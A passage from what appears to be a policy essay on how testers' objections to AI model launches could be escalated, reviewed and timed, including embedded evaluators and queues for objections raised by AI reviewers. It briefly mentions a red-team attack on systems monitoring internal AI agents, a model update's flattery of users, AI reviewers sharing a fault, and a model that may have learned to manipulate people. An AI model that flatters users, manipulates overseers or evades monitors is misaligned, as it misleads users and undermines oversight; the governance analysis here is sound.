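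*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which concerns models that companies use internally, proposes taking the final decision away from executives. One team would evaluate each model, and a separate, more senior and independent board would decide whether to deploy it. This avoids the problem of appealing against the chief executive, but the board would have to be available for every deployment, which seems more realistic for a few major models than for frequent chatbot updates.

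Outside evaluators who already work inside the company could be better first readers of objections. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. Serious findings would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in exceptional cases to the government.

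Under this proposal, evaluators would first report a finding to a named employee, so that it doesn't stay with the team under review. That employee may want to play the finding down or lack the authority to act on it, so evaluators could also go to an oversight body, which would need to be independent and able to compel action. If both fail, a government agency could investigate, though developers may be less willing to give access to evaluators who can report to one. Developers would also have to explain publicly why they rejected any key recommendation.

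Two trials suggest that such access is practical. In March 2026, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of hearing about it. During the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, stay six days instead of the planned two so they could clarify open questions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

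Charnock and colleagues write mainly about how developers use AI internally, so giving evaluators a role in launches would extend their idea. An evaluator who already knows the systems could read an override in an hour. But evaluators who depend on a developer for access, or hope to work there, may soften their criticism. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with the developer.

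In the sample procedure, the chief executive's overrides could go to an embedded evaluator and one director from outside the company. These two reviewers would have two working days to send an override back once or call a meeting of the full safety committee. They couldn't stop a launch that the company can reverse. The company should set out their role in a contract or its charter, since Turner concludes from his experience that review bodies must be impossible to dissolve quietly.

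The appeal should also bypass the chief executive automatically, so the tester doesn't have to ask for an exception. Anthropic has had a similar rule for its Responsible Scaling Officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's promise of a way to report that officer's conduct to the board. The review scores the company's commitments on speaking up at 90%, but the commitments it quotes mostly cover reporting breaches and protecting the people who report them, not disputed launches.

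### Would testers use it?

Most people with a concern seem to raise it inside the company first. *Call on AI Companies* cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, showing that three quarters of its whistleblower award winners had first tried to resolve the problem internally. The post argues that AI staff will do the same, particularly when a concern is less clear-cut than fraud. Award winners are an unusual group, though, because they all eventually went to the regulator and gave it useful information.

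Testers also need to know what will happen to their objection. In 2025 *Call on AI Companies* found that five of the six developers it looked at had not published their whistleblowing policies. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants those policies to include deadlines for investigation and feedback, a way to appeal and guarantees of independence. The same reasoning applies to ordinary objections, because staff can't judge whether a process is safe to use if they can't read its rules.

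Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting a surrogate present objections for staff who fear reprisal, so that they stay anonymous. She also wants each dispute to go to a panel of three people outside the objector's chain of command, modelled on the NRC's, because reporting dissent alone puts leaders under little obligation to respond. A surrogate would work less well in a team of four testers, where colleagues could guess who objected. It would also slow triage, which depends on asking the tester what they noticed.

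*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls legal protection for whistleblowers critical for exposing risks, but says that existing laws vary greatly in how well they work. A company can promise more than the law requires. For example, if a tester objects to a launch, the company could have someone outside the tester's team check the tester's next appraisal.

Even good rules may achieve little if launch dates decide everyone's bonus. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that weak signals of danger change a system only if the surrounding authority, incentives and decision-making structures allow it. It also warns against treating a safety culture as a tool that managers can install. Outside auditors could look for this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says they should examine both whether a developer has safety policies and whether it actively looks for hidden weaknesses before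 these cause incidents. Auditors could start by reading a sample of the year's objections and answers.

### A shorter clock for routine updates

A six-day procedure is too slow for a product that changes every week. For routine updates, a company could shorten it to three working days, with triage on the day of the objection, then one day each for the check, the answer and the decision. That schedule is realistic only if the company keeps tests ready for common complaints.

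The size of a change is a poor guide to whether an update is routine. OpenAI expected HH to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance. It later concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch. HH combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Testers should therefore judge the combined model, and the time limit on a hold should depend on how many people will use the model and how quickly the company can withdraw it.

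HH would have qualified for the three-day clock by the second measure, since OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day, but not by the first, since it went to all ChatGPT users. A release to a small group could have had the three-day clock and the full release the six-day one. Someone outside the product team should decide which clock applies, because the team has an incentive to call every launch routine.

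### When thousands of AI reviewers object

The procedure depends on objections being rare, but a company can have thousands of AI systems review a model before launch. Suppose 1,000 AI reviewers examine a sound model, and each has a 0.5% chance of raising a false alarm. If their errors are independent, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will object. Letting any one of them trigger a hold would delay almost every launch.

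The AI reviewers' errors probably won't be independent, because many of the reviewers may be copies of the same model. Three hundred identical complaints could then come from one mistake. The reviewers could also all miss the same fault, particularly if they share it. Reviewers trained on users' thumbs-up clicks, for example, might have rated HH's flattery highly. A company should therefore use models from several developers and give more weight to distinct examples that staff can reproduce than to the number of objections.

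There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. Charnock and colleagues report that the Hugging Face investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Newer models may do better, and a company can measure whether they do. It could plant known faults in 1,000 test conversations and estimate the share that an AI reviewer catches to within about three percentage points. A human tester might take decades to build a record that precise. The test would not show how well the reviewer finds faults that nobody has thought of.

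Objections raised by AI systems could go into a separate queue that doesn't block the launch. Software would group the duplicates and try to reproduce each fault, and a person would read the best example in each group. If that person found the objection convincing and could defend it, they would file it under their own name and start the clock. Reading the examples from ten groups, at 15 minutes each, would take two and a half hours. The launch approval should state how many groups nobody had read, so that a company couldn't ignore the queue without someone signing a record of it.

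A reviewer with a good record of finding planted faults might eventually be allowed to trigger a one-day hold by itself. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms already gives its monitoring system a similar influence over training and testing. But whoever does the triage should read the original conversations, not just an AI summary. Hastings-Woodhouse would bar the person who carries out emergency pauses from any contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
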